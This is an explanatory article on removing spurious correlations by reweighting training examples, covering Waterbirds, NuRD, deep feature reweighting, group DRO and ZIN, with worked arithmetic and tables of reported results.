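# Reweighting training examples by learned representations to remove spurious correlations without group labels

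## What is a spurious correlation, and how can reweighting the data remove it?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a dependence between an example's label and some other property of the input that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. For example, photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of penguins mostly show snow, so a classifier can score well by recognising the ground. It may then misclassify a cow on snow. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

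One family of remedies gives more weight in training to examples that contradict the correlation. Computing the weights is simple arithmetic if someone has recorded the misleading property for every training example, but usually nobody has. Several methods published since 2020 try to reweight the data using what a neural network has learned in place of the missing record.

### The Waterbirds task and its vocabulary

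In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that has become a standard illustration of a spurious correlation. They pasted birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

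In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the background is the *nuisance*, a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not define the class. Some papers call it the bias or the spurious attribute. The properties that do define the class, such as the shape of the bill, are the *core features*, and they stay predictive when the background changes. Examples that share both a label and a nuisance value form a *group*, so Waterbirds has four groups, and a *group label* is an annotation of which group an image belongs to. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are *majority examples*, and images in the other two groups are *minority examples*. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls these bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, and defines an example as bias-aligned if a rule based on the nuisance alone would classify it correctly.

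Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally in that average, and few of the images are minority examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that a model trained on Waterbirds can reach 95% accuracy on data like the training set while ignoring the bird completely.

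Average accuracy therefore hides the failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, by ERM with standard settings, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 73.8% from the same kind of network, so a method's gain over ERM is hard to interpret without knowing which ERM result it is measured against.

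Sixty per cent is poor, but a model that used only the background would score zero, so the network must have learned something about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing their ERM network the same birds on a plain grey background, where its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained from the start on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. So ordinary training had learned the core features almost as well as it could have, but the network's final predictions also relied too heavily on the background. This is encouraging for reweighting, which only has to change how much each kind of feature counts.

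### A worked example

A training set of 1,000 images might contain 450 waterbirds on water, 50 waterbirds on land, 450 landbirds on land and 50 landbirds on water. A classifier that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird would have an average accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy would be 0% on both minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Now suppose a second rule uses the shape of the bird and is right 85% of the time in every group. It would be the better choice for classifying birds in a new place, but the first rule has higher average training accuracy, 90% compared with 85%.

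The remedy is to multiply the loss on each image by the weight

p(y) / p(y|z),

where y is the label and z the nuisance. The numerator is the share of that label in the whole training set. The denominator is its share among images with the same background. Half of all the images show waterbirds, so p(y) is 0.5 for both labels. Of the 500 images with a water background, 450 show waterbirds, so for a waterbird on water p(y|z) is 0.9 and the weight is 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. The other 50 images with water show landbirds. For them p(y|z) is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The land backgrounds mirror this.

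| Group | Images | Accuracy of the background rule | Weight per image | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 100% | 5/9 | 250 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0% | 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 100% | 5/9 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0% | 5 | 250 |

Each group now has a total weight of 250, and the weights still sum to 1,000. Label and background are now independent, meaning that knowing the background does not change the probability of the label. Waterbirds make up 250 of the 500 units on water, 250 of the 500 on land, and 500 of the 1,000 overall, so the probability of a waterbird is one half in every case. The background rule now scores 50%, the same as random guessing, while the shape rule still scores 85%. Reweighting has reversed the ranking of the two rules without adding or changing any photographs.

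### Where the weight comes from

The same formula holds beyond this example. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derive it by assuming that the association between label and nuisance may differ from place to place, but the inputs that go with a given label and nuisance value stay the same. For example, waterbirds may appear in forests more often in one country than in another, but a photograph of a waterbird in a forest looks the same in both.

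Write x for the image. The training distribution then splits into three factors:

p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|y, z).

Only the middle factor carries the spurious correlation. Replacing it with p(y) gives a distribution in which the background has no bearing on the label:

p(z) · p(y) · p(x|y, z).

Puli and colleagues call this the *nuisance-randomised distribution*. Nobody has data from it, but dividing its density by the training density leaves only p(y)/p(y|z). Weighting each training example by this ratio lets us estimate averages under the nuisance-randomised distribution from the training data.

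The division works only if p(y|z) is never zero. If the 1,000 images had included no waterbirds on land, there would be nothing to multiply by 5, and no choice of weights could balance the data. The condition that every nuisance value occurs with every label is called *overlap*. Once the label and background are independent, features that reflect only the background are useless for prediction. But Puli and colleagues show that features that mix label and nuisance can still mislead a model after reweighting, and they add a second training step to deal with them.

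Independence does not require groups of equal size, although the worked example produces both. The real Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. These counts come from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose text matches them to the wrong groups; the matching here follows from the 95% rule and the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report. With these counts, the formula gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 14.7, a landbird on water 5.2, a landbird on land 0.78 and a waterbird on water 0.27. The weighted group sizes, in the same order, are roughly 825, 953, 2,729 and 288. These are far from equal, but waterbirds now make up 23% of the weight on both land and water, which matches their share of the whole set.

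Sagawa and colleagues tried a similar method, in which each example's weight is the inverse of its group's frequency. All groups then carry the same total weight, which balances the two labels and removes their correlation with the background. With 450, 50, 450 and 50 images, the two methods give the same weights up to a constant factor, because labels and backgrounds both split evenly. This method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% under ERM to 88.0%. On MultiNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, it did slightly worse than ERM, at 64.8% against 66.4%. Knowing the groups therefore makes the weights easy to compute but doesn't guarantee that training with them will improve the network.

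### The missing nuisance

The calculations above all used z, the background of each image. Without it, we cannot count how many of the images on water show landbirds, so we cannot compute p(y|z). Annotation is expensive, but not knowing what to annotate may be the bigger obstacle. Qiu and colleagues stress that people who train a model on real data often do not know in advance what the spurious feature is.

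These methods therefore need a stand-in for z, which they take from a *representation*, the vector of features that a trained network computes from an input. In *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025) treat the representation as containing a core part and a spurious part, but concede that the two are entangled and hard to separate. So they train an auxiliary network, a *biased model*, to have features dominated by the nuisance. They then treat those features as if they were the nuisance and choose weights that make the features as nearly independent of the label as possible.

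Even a fairly accurate stand-in for the background can leave much of the spurious correlation in place. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 images, the stand-in identifies the background correctly for 90% of the images in each group. The images it labels as water then include 410 waterbirds and 90 landbirds, so the formula gives them weights of about 0.61 and 2.78, compared with 0.56 and 5 using the true background. After this weighting, waterbirds on water have a total weight of 372 and waterbirds on land 128. The background rule would still be right 74% of the time, keeping about 60% of its original advantage over chance.

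A stand-in can also fail by encoding the bird as well as the background. If the auxiliary network has learned both, its features may predict the label perfectly on the training set. Then p(y|z), computed with those features as z, equals 1 for every image, so every weight equals 0.5 and the reweighted data have the same distribution as the original. The stand-in has to encode the background but not the bird, even though it comes from a network trained on images in which the two nearly always agree.

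### Where group labels may still enter

A claim that a method works "without group labels" can mean several things, because such labels have three possible uses.

Group labels can be used in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues study, minimises the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues need fewer group labels because they retrain only the last layer of an ERM network, using a smaller set in which all groups are the same size.

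Group labels can also be used in validation, where researchers choose settings such as the length of training by testing on held-out examples. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train one model, then train a second with extra weight on the training examples the first misclassified. They use group labels only to choose settings, not in either round of training. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes a setting in which only the validation examples have group labels, and notes that some methods use those labels to select a model while others use them for training.

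The remaining use of group labels is in testing. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the groups in the test set, so even a method that avoids group labels everywhere else needs them for evaluation. This doesn't help the model, as long as nobody changes the settings after seeing the score.

### The test sets

*Waterbirds* is the smallest of the five datasets that recur in this literature. Its training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so results on that group are sensitive to small changes. Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets, but not in the training set.

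*CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the nuisance variable. About 94% of the blond people in the dataset are women, according to Qiu and colleagues, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

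*CivilComments* is an example of the problem in text. The task is to classify each of 450,000 online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of particular demographic identities are the nuisance. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, pairs eight identities with the two labels to make 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

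The remaining two datasets are artificial, which lets researchers set the strength of the correlation. Nam and colleagues use versions in which between 95% and 99.5% of the training examples are majority examples. *Corrupted CIFAR-10* starts from 50,000 small pictures of ten kinds of object and pairs each kind with a form of image damage such as fog, snow or pixelation. *Coloured MNIST* starts from 60,000 handwritten digits and pairs each digit with a colour.

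Coloured MNIST also shows that a strong correlation is not always harmful. Nam and colleagues trained a network to identify the digit, using data with 99% majority examples. It scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they made colour the label and the digit the nuisance, accuracy was 99.97%, even though the correlation was just as strong. They argue that a nuisance does harm only when it is easier to learn than the label.

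## How does reweighting work when the nuisance is known?

The weight p(y)/p(y|z) is easy to compute when the nuisance is a choice between land and water. It is harder when the nuisance is richer, such as the pixels around the edge of an X-ray, because estimating p(y|z) then requires a model. Even after reweighting, a classifier may still rely on features that blend label and nuisance. Puli and colleagues designed *Nuisance-Randomised Distillation* (NuRD) to address both problems. It needs the nuisance for every training example, but not at test time.

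### A family of distributions

NuRD's guarantees apply to a family of distributions of the form

p_D(x, y, z) = p(y) · p_D(z|y) · p(x|y, z).

Only the factor with the subscript D differs between members. The weight formula relies on this assumption, with the added condition that each label has the same frequency in every member. Because p(y) is fixed, p_D(z|y) also determines p_D(y|z), which is needed to compute the weight.

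The training data come from one distribution in a family, and the aim is a model that works on every distribution in that family. If the label frequencies will be different at test time and we know what they will be, we can first weight the training data to match them.

Puli and colleagues measure performance by how close a model's predicted probabilities are to the true ones. Their baseline ignores the image and assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency, p(y). A model that learned the training correlation can do worse than this baseline when the correlation reverses, because it assigns high probability to the wrong labels.

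### Estimating the weights

When the nuisance is a border of pixels, hardly any two images share the same value, so we cannot estimate p(y|z) by counting. NuRD instead trains a separate network to predict the label from the nuisance alone, and uses the probability this network gives to an image's true label as the estimate of p(y|z).

A flexible network can memorise which label goes with which border, even if the borders contain no trace of the bird. It then assigns probability 1 to every training image's true label, so the weights leave the correlation intact. The same happens when the stand-in for the nuisance encodes the bird.

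NuRD avoids this by *cross-fitting*. It splits the training data into several parts, or folds, and computes the weights for each fold using a new network trained on the other folds. Because the network was not trained on the images it is weighting, it can only apply patterns that carry over from the other folds. If 90% of the birds with watery borders are waterbirds, it should give a new watery border a probability of about 0.9 for waterbird and 0.1 for landbird, which leads to weights of 5/9 and 5.

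Held-out estimates can still be inaccurate. Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to be overconfident, and this can cause large errors in the weights when probabilities are small. If the true probability is 0.1 and the network outputs 0.02, the weight becomes 25 instead of 5.

They also tried generating new images with the label and the nuisance drawn independently, instead of reweighting existing ones. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real photographs.

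### Features that mix label and nuisance

Reweighting is enough if each feature depends on either the label or the nuisance. Some features depend on both, and Puli and colleagues give a simple numerical example. The label y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The nuisance z has mean a·y and variance 0.5, so the number a sets the strength and direction of the correlation. The model sees two measurements:

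x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5

x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5.

If a = 1 in training, ordinary training produces a model that does worse than the baseline when a = −1. Reweighting makes y and z independent, and the best prediction of y becomes roughly 0.30x₁ + 0.38x₂. The coefficient on x₂ is larger because x₂ is less noisy, so z does not fully cancel and about 0.09z remains in the prediction.

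In the reweighted data, this leftover is only noise. In another member of the family, z is correlated with the label again and shifts the prediction. The damage is small at first. The reweighted model still beats the baseline at a = −1 and falls below it only when a drops below about −4.3. Reweighting alone therefore helps a great deal in this example, but it doesn't guarantee better performance than the baseline on every member of the family.

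Adding the two measurements solves the problem, because z cancels and x₁ + x₂ equals 2y plus noise. Puli and colleagues call this sum an *uncorrelating representation*. A representation r(x) is uncorrelating if the label and nuisance are independent given r(x) under the nuisance-randomised distribution, so that knowing the nuisance as well as r(x) doesn't help predict the label. The original pair of measurements is not uncorrelating, because someone who also knew z could subtract it and predict y better.

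The guarantee follows from Bayes' rule. For an uncorrelating representation, the probability of the label under the nuisance-randomised distribution is

p(y|r) = p(y) · p(r|y, z) / Σ p(y′) · p(r|y′, z),

where the sum runs over the possible labels y′, and any z that can occur with r gives the same answer. Every quantity on the right is the same for all members of the family. Puli and colleagues prove that this prediction does at least as well as the baseline on every member.

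### The optimality theorem

Doing no worse than the baseline is a weak requirement, since a representation that gives the same output for every image would meet it. The theorem identifies the best uncorrelating representation. It assumes the family described above, with p_D(z|y) positive and bounded for every label and nuisance value. It also assumes that there is a *maximally blocking* representation r*, which is an uncorrelating representation such that, given r* and the nuisance, no other uncorrelating representation adds information about the label. An example would be the animal cut out of its background when the task is to tell cows from penguins.

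Under these assumptions, r* performs at least as well as every other uncorrelating representation on every member of the family. It also contains the most information about the label under the nuisance-randomised distribution, and any uncorrelating representation that contains as much performs equally well. The number of legs would therefore work as well as the whole animal, since it is enough to separate cows from penguins.

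We can therefore look for the best representation using the reweighted training data alone. But the theorem assumes that r* exists and that we know the nuisance-randomised distribution exactly. It also compares r* only with other uncorrelating representations, so a model that uses the background can still do better wherever the correlation holds.

### Distillation

NuRD's second step, *distillation*, trains a representation and a classifier together on the reweighted data. It maximises

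E[log p(y|r(x))] − λ · I([y, r(x)]; z).

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the label. The second penalizes mutual information between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when two variables are independent. λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in all the experiments.

A weaker penalty would fit the definition of an uncorrelating representation, but training could then get stuck on a useless solution, such as a representation that records only whether there is snow. This representation is uncorrelating because snow does not predict the animal in the reweighted data, but the stronger penalty excludes it.

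The penalty can also exclude useful representations. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a clue matches the label 90% of the time for half of the nuisance values and 50% of the time for the rest. The best model needs information about the nuisance to determine when the clue is reliable, but the penalty prevents it from using that information.

NuRD estimates the mutual information by training another network, the *critic*. The critic receives a label, a representation and a nuisance value, and predicts whether all three come from the same image or the nuisance value comes from a different one. If its predictions are no better than chance, the nuisance is independent of the label and the representation. Training alternates between improving the critic and improving the classifier.

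### The chest X-ray experiment

Puli and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, whose images differ in ways unrelated to disease. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy images from CheXpert. The test data reversed these proportions. Half the images in both the training and test data showed pneumonia, so guessing would score 50%.

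The training set had 12,446 images and the test set 400, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. NuRD used a four-pixel border of each image as the nuisance. This border lies outside the lungs and contains no physiological signs of pneumonia. Scanners affect the whole image, so cropping could not have removed the problem, but the border carries enough trace of the scanner to serve as a measurement of the nuisance.

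On held-out data with the training correlation, ERM scored 89% and NuRD 75%. On the reversed test data, ERM fell to 37% and NuRD scored 61%. These are averages over ten runs. The same pattern appeared in their other three experiments, which also reversed the correlation at test time:

| Task | ERM, training correlation | ERM, reversed | NuRD, training correlation | NuRD, reversed | Reference accuracy |
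|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mixed features | 84% | 39% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured MNIST (two digits) | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds (90% correlation) | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% | none |

For the simulated data, the reference is the best linear uncorrelating representation. For Coloured MNIST, it is the highest accuracy possible without colour, and for Waterbirds, it is a model trained on data without the correlation. The X-ray task has no reference because the collections do not record all the factors that link the label to the image. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that both models are too inaccurate for clinical use. The result is still notable because they chose their models using only held-out training data and its reweighted version, without examples from the reversed distribution.

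### Weights combined with a distance penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine the same weights with a different penalty, and they measure the effect of each part. Their nuisance has only two values, such as land and water. The penalty uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. To compute it, we take some function of the representation and compare its weighted average over the images on water with its weighted average over those on land. The MMD is the largest such difference over a broad class of functions. With the class they use, it is zero only when the representation has the same distribution on both backgrounds. Training minimises

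weighted loss + α · MMD²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty must be computed with the weights. In the original Waterbirds data, most birds on water are waterbirds, so even a representation of the bird alone has different distributions on water and land. An unweighted penalty would push the network to discard the features that define the class. After weighting, both backgrounds have the same mix of birds, so the penalty no longer conflicts with classifying the birds.

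The penalty in turn helps the reweighting, because large weights make estimates noisy. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the nuisance agrees with the label in a fraction π of the images. By a standard approximation, an average over n weighted images is about as noisy as one over 4π(1 − π)n unweighted images. For 1,000 weighted images, that is 360 unweighted images at π = 0.9 and only about 40 at π = 0.99.

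The penalty compensates by limiting what the model can fit. Makar and colleagues analyse this for linear models. They show that a small MMD forces the model to put little weight on the direction between the average image on water and the average image on land, so accidental patterns in that direction affect the model less. If the data vary three times as much along this direction as across the others, their upper bound on the model's complexity falls by a factor of about 3.2 when the MMD is zero. This compares bounds, not actual errors, but one of their experiments supports the idea. The penalty still improved the results on a version of Waterbirds with no correlation in the training data, and so no shortcut to remove.

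They also tested the method on CheXpert, with sex as the nuisance. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Correlation removed at test time | Training correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
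| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75 when the correlation disappeared and made almost no difference when it held. The gain from the weights is harder to judge because ordinary training may be a poor baseline. It scored only 0.71 on data like its training set, where it should do well, and its results varied widely over the five runs.

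### Methods that use group labels

If the nuisance has only a few values, researchers can weight groups of examples directly. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it during training when the group's loss is high. A rare group that is easy to classify therefore does not keep a large weight, whereas the formula p(y)/p(y|z) does not account for difficulty.

*Group-balanced subsampling* discards images until all groups are the same size, then trains as usual. On Waterbirds this means keeping 56 images from each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Puli and colleagues point out that this can't work with a nuisance such as an X-ray border, because almost every image would be its own group. Group DRO has the same limitation.

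*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) is the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues. They fit the new last layer by logistic regression on a group-balanced subset of the validation set, and this takes little computation. The subset is small compared with the number of features, so they add a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. They also average the results from ten random balanced subsets.

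Using held-out data matters here too, as it does for NuRD's weights. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on images from the original training set worked significantly worse. They report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
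| Subsampling | training set | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not reported |
| Group DRO | training set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO without group labels for the training set, but it fits its last layer to validation data that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Subsampling does well on the two image datasets but is almost nine percentage points behind group DRO on MultiNLI.

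DFR cannot recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the nuisance, and whose bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit matched the object's class in every training image, the ERM network scored 0% on its worst group. Refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy if the object was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

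Refitting the last layer had a similarly limited effect in another of their experiments. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, tend to classify objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. Their standard network followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on those images reached 81.4%.

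### When overlap fails

NuRD and the method of Makar and colleagues both require overlap, but the weighted data lose usable information even before overlap fails completely, because 4π(1 − π) approaches zero as the correlation π approaches 1.

Overlap also restricts what can serve as the nuisance. A more detailed nuisance can capture more of the spurious correlation, but it may also predict the label almost perfectly, which pushes p(y|z) towards 0 or 1. If the nuisance were the whole image, it would determine the label and overlap would fail completely. The X-ray border works better because it leaves out the lungs.

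DFR can work even when the main training set lacks overlap, because its balanced data may come from elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their grey-background test with a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% on the grey ones. The network had learned to recognise the birds without seeing any minority examples, but DFR would still need some to retrain the last layer.

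### A nuisance that causes the label

We can check the data for overlap, but whether the nuisance is spurious depends on how it and the label are causally related. Makar and colleagues assume that the two are correlated but that neither causes the other. This is reasonable for birds and backgrounds, since moving a gull to a forest does not change its species.

Age is a more difficult nuisance because it may affect the disease itself. Suppose a model predicts disease progression from a scan. Age may correlate with the outcome partly because one hospital happens to treat older and sicker patients, which is a spurious correlation, and partly because of its effect on the disease. Replacing p(y|z) with p(y) removes both connections and trains the model for a population in which age has no bearing on the disease. The weights are still easy to compute, but they remove information that would have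 been useful in every hospital. The assumption of a fixed p(y) would also fail, because a hospital with older patients would have more severe cases.

*Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) also mentions age as a nuisance that can be biologically relevant. The paper extends NuRD to meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. McConnell states that weights alone are sufficient when the nuisance has no causal effect on the "outcome", but uses that term for the input x, not the label. The condition therefore concerns mixed features and does not cover a nuisance that causes the label.

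McConnell finds another way a nuisance can do harm. In simulated data similar to the mixed-feature example, each task added its own constant to both measurements. Giving an ordinary meta-learning model accurate information about this constant improved its predictions when the training correlation held. When the correlation changed and the model had only a few examples of the new task, the same information made its predictions much worse. The information let the model infer the nuisance more precisely, and so rely on it more. With NuRD's two steps and a critic that also received the information, it improved predictions in both situations.

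## Can a nuisance be identified from inputs and labels alone?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone can't determine which features are core and which are spurious, however large the dataset. Every method that works without group labels therefore adds an assumption, and can fail badly on data where that assumption is false.

### Two explanations for the same data

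Suppose we have 800 images of handwritten digits in red or green ink, each with one of two labels. Each shape and each colour goes with one label. The shape matches the label in 600 images (75%) and the colour matches it in 680 (85%).

Lin and colleagues describe two processes that could have produced these proportions. In both, the images come in equal numbers from two *environments*, meaning sources of data in which the nuisance is related to the label differently. In the *shape process*, the shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors, and the colour, which is the nuisance, is then chosen to match the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the *colour process*, the colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors, and the shape is the nuisance, which matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

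| What matches the label | Shape process, environment 1 | Shape process, environment 2 | Colour process, environment 1 | Colour process, environment 2 | Total for either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 240 | 270 | 272 | 238 | 510 |
| Shape only | 60 | 30 | 48 | 42 | 90 |
| Colour only | 80 | 90 | 68 | 102 | 170 |
| Neither | 20 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The processes give identical totals, so nobody could use the pooled images to tell them apart, but knowing which environment each image came from would make this possible. In the shape process, for example, shape matches the label in 300 of the 400 images in each environment, while colour matches it in 320 images in one environment and 360 in another.

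The choice of process determines the weights. If colour is the nuisance, the formula p(y)/p(y|z) gives a weight of 0.59 to images whose colour matches the label and 3.33 to the rest. Colour then predicts the label no better than chance, while shape is still right 75% of the time. If shape is the nuisance, the weights are 0.67 for images whose shape matches the label and 2 for the rest, and only colour remains predictive. Using the wrong set of weights removes the core feature's correlation with the label and keeps the nuisance's. We can't use predictive accuracy to choose between the sets, because colour is the better predictor in both processes.

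### The theorem

Lin and colleagues define the core features as the direct causes of the label. They prove that, for any process of the kind they consider, another process produces the same distribution of inputs and labels but has a nuisance feature among the causes of the label.

The proof is short when there is a single core feature c. With z as the nuisance and y as the label, we can factorise their joint distribution in either order:

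p(c) · p(y|c) · p(z|c, y) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(c|y, z).

The left side describes the original process, and the right side describes one that draws the nuisance first, then the label given the nuisance, then the core feature given both. The images depend only on c and z, so their distribution is also the same under both processes. If there are several core features, the proof swaps only one of them with the nuisance, but this is still enough to make the core features impossible to identify.

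The alternative process may be absurd. For Waterbirds, it would be one in which the background determines the bird's species. We can reject it because of what we know about birds, but not from the photographs and labels alone.

### An experiment with both processes

Lin and colleagues built a dataset of coloured digits for each process and tested several methods on data where the nuisance matched the label only 10% of the time. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which received the environment of each training image, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. *Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) infers the environments from the errors of an ERM model and then proceeds similarly. They also tested *learning from failure*, Nam and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model fits poorly.

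| Method | Environments given | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |

The pooled training data have the same distribution in both cases, so the training problem is the same for methods without environments, and only the tests differ. Their training accuracies were almost the same in the two cases, at 86.4% and 86.3% for ERM. A classifier using colour alone would score 10% when shape is core and 85% when colour is core, while one using shape alone would score 75% when shape is core and 10% when colour is core. ERM and learning from failure scored close to the colour-only classifier and EIIL scored close to the shape-only one, while only IRM did well on both tests.

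The result for learning from failure is less clear evidence for the theorem. The method is meant to suppress whichever feature is easier to learn, presumably colour here, so it should have succeeded when shape was the core feature. Its poor score in that case probably reflects a weakness in the method.

### Assuming that the nuisance is easy or common

Methods that train a biased model usually assume that the nuisance is easier to learn than the core features. Nuisances that are not easier to learn may do little harm, as Nam and colleagues argue, but applying a correction can still be harmful. When colour was the core feature, ERM scored 80.1% without any correction, and EIIL scored 17.8%.

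The assumption can also fail because the biased model learns the core feature as well as the nuisance. Lin and colleagues simulated data in which the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the nuisance agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. In the worst test environment, EIIL scored 16.8% and ERM 57.3%. They suggest that EIIL's biased model may have learned both features.

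Another common assumption is that the nuisance agrees with the label in most examples, so the exceptions are the minority examples that need more weight. But a useful core feature also agrees with the label in most examples. Of the 800 images, 120 have a label that disagrees with the colour and 200 have one that disagrees with the shape, and rarity doesn't show which set should get more weight. A rare example may also be mislabelled, or an unusual member of its class. The assumption is safer on data like Waterbirds, where the bird almost always determines the label, so an example that breaks a simple rule is more likely to be one where the nuisance disagrees with the label.

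### Using auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues propose using an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place at which a photograph was taken. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments using this variable. It then penalises features whose relationship with the label changes between environments. The auxiliary variable must meet two conditions:

- Once the core features are known, it provides no further information about the label.
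- For every nuisance feature, some division based on it changes how that feature relates to the label.

Under some technical assumptions, these conditions guarantee that ZIN selects exactly the core features. Lin and colleagues also show that if either condition fails, a different set of features can outscore the core features.

A variable that directly causes the label, or results from it, breaks the first condition. So does using the label to divide the examples into groups. For example, we could put the 600 images whose shape matches the label in one group and the other 200 in another. Shape would then be right for 100% of the images in one group and 0% in the other, so it would look unstable even if it were the core feature. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL can have this problem because it can assign each training example to an environment separately.

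One test of ZIN used CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the nuisance. ZIN did not receive gender, but it could use other annotations, such as whether a person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM. With four it reached 63.5%, and with seven 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM, which used gender to define the environments. The extra annotations helped, but someone had to collect them. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which may be more visible when a person smiles and so may not meet the first condition.

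On a task with satellite data, ZIN's score depended on which variable it used. The models learned to recognise types of land cover outside Africa and were tested in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, while ERM scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the direct information that climate contains about land cover.

### How different the environments must be

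Even known environments help only if the relationship between the nuisance and the label differs between them. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments of the shape process, each would have the same proportions as the pooled data, and the ambiguity would remain.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference as *environment diversity*, written γ. Let μₑⱼ(c) be the average value of nuisance feature j in environment e among examples with core features c. Then

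γ² = E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ μₑⱼ(c) − minₑ μₑⱼ(c))² ].

For each value of the core features, we measure how much each nuisance feature's average differs between environments and keep the largest gap. We then square these gaps, average the squares over the core features and take the square root.

The zero-diversity result concerns a linear model in which each nuisance feature is a multiple of the label plus noise. If the multiples are the same in every environment, so is the distribution of the data. Every set of features then looks equally stable, and more data cannot help identify the nuisance features.

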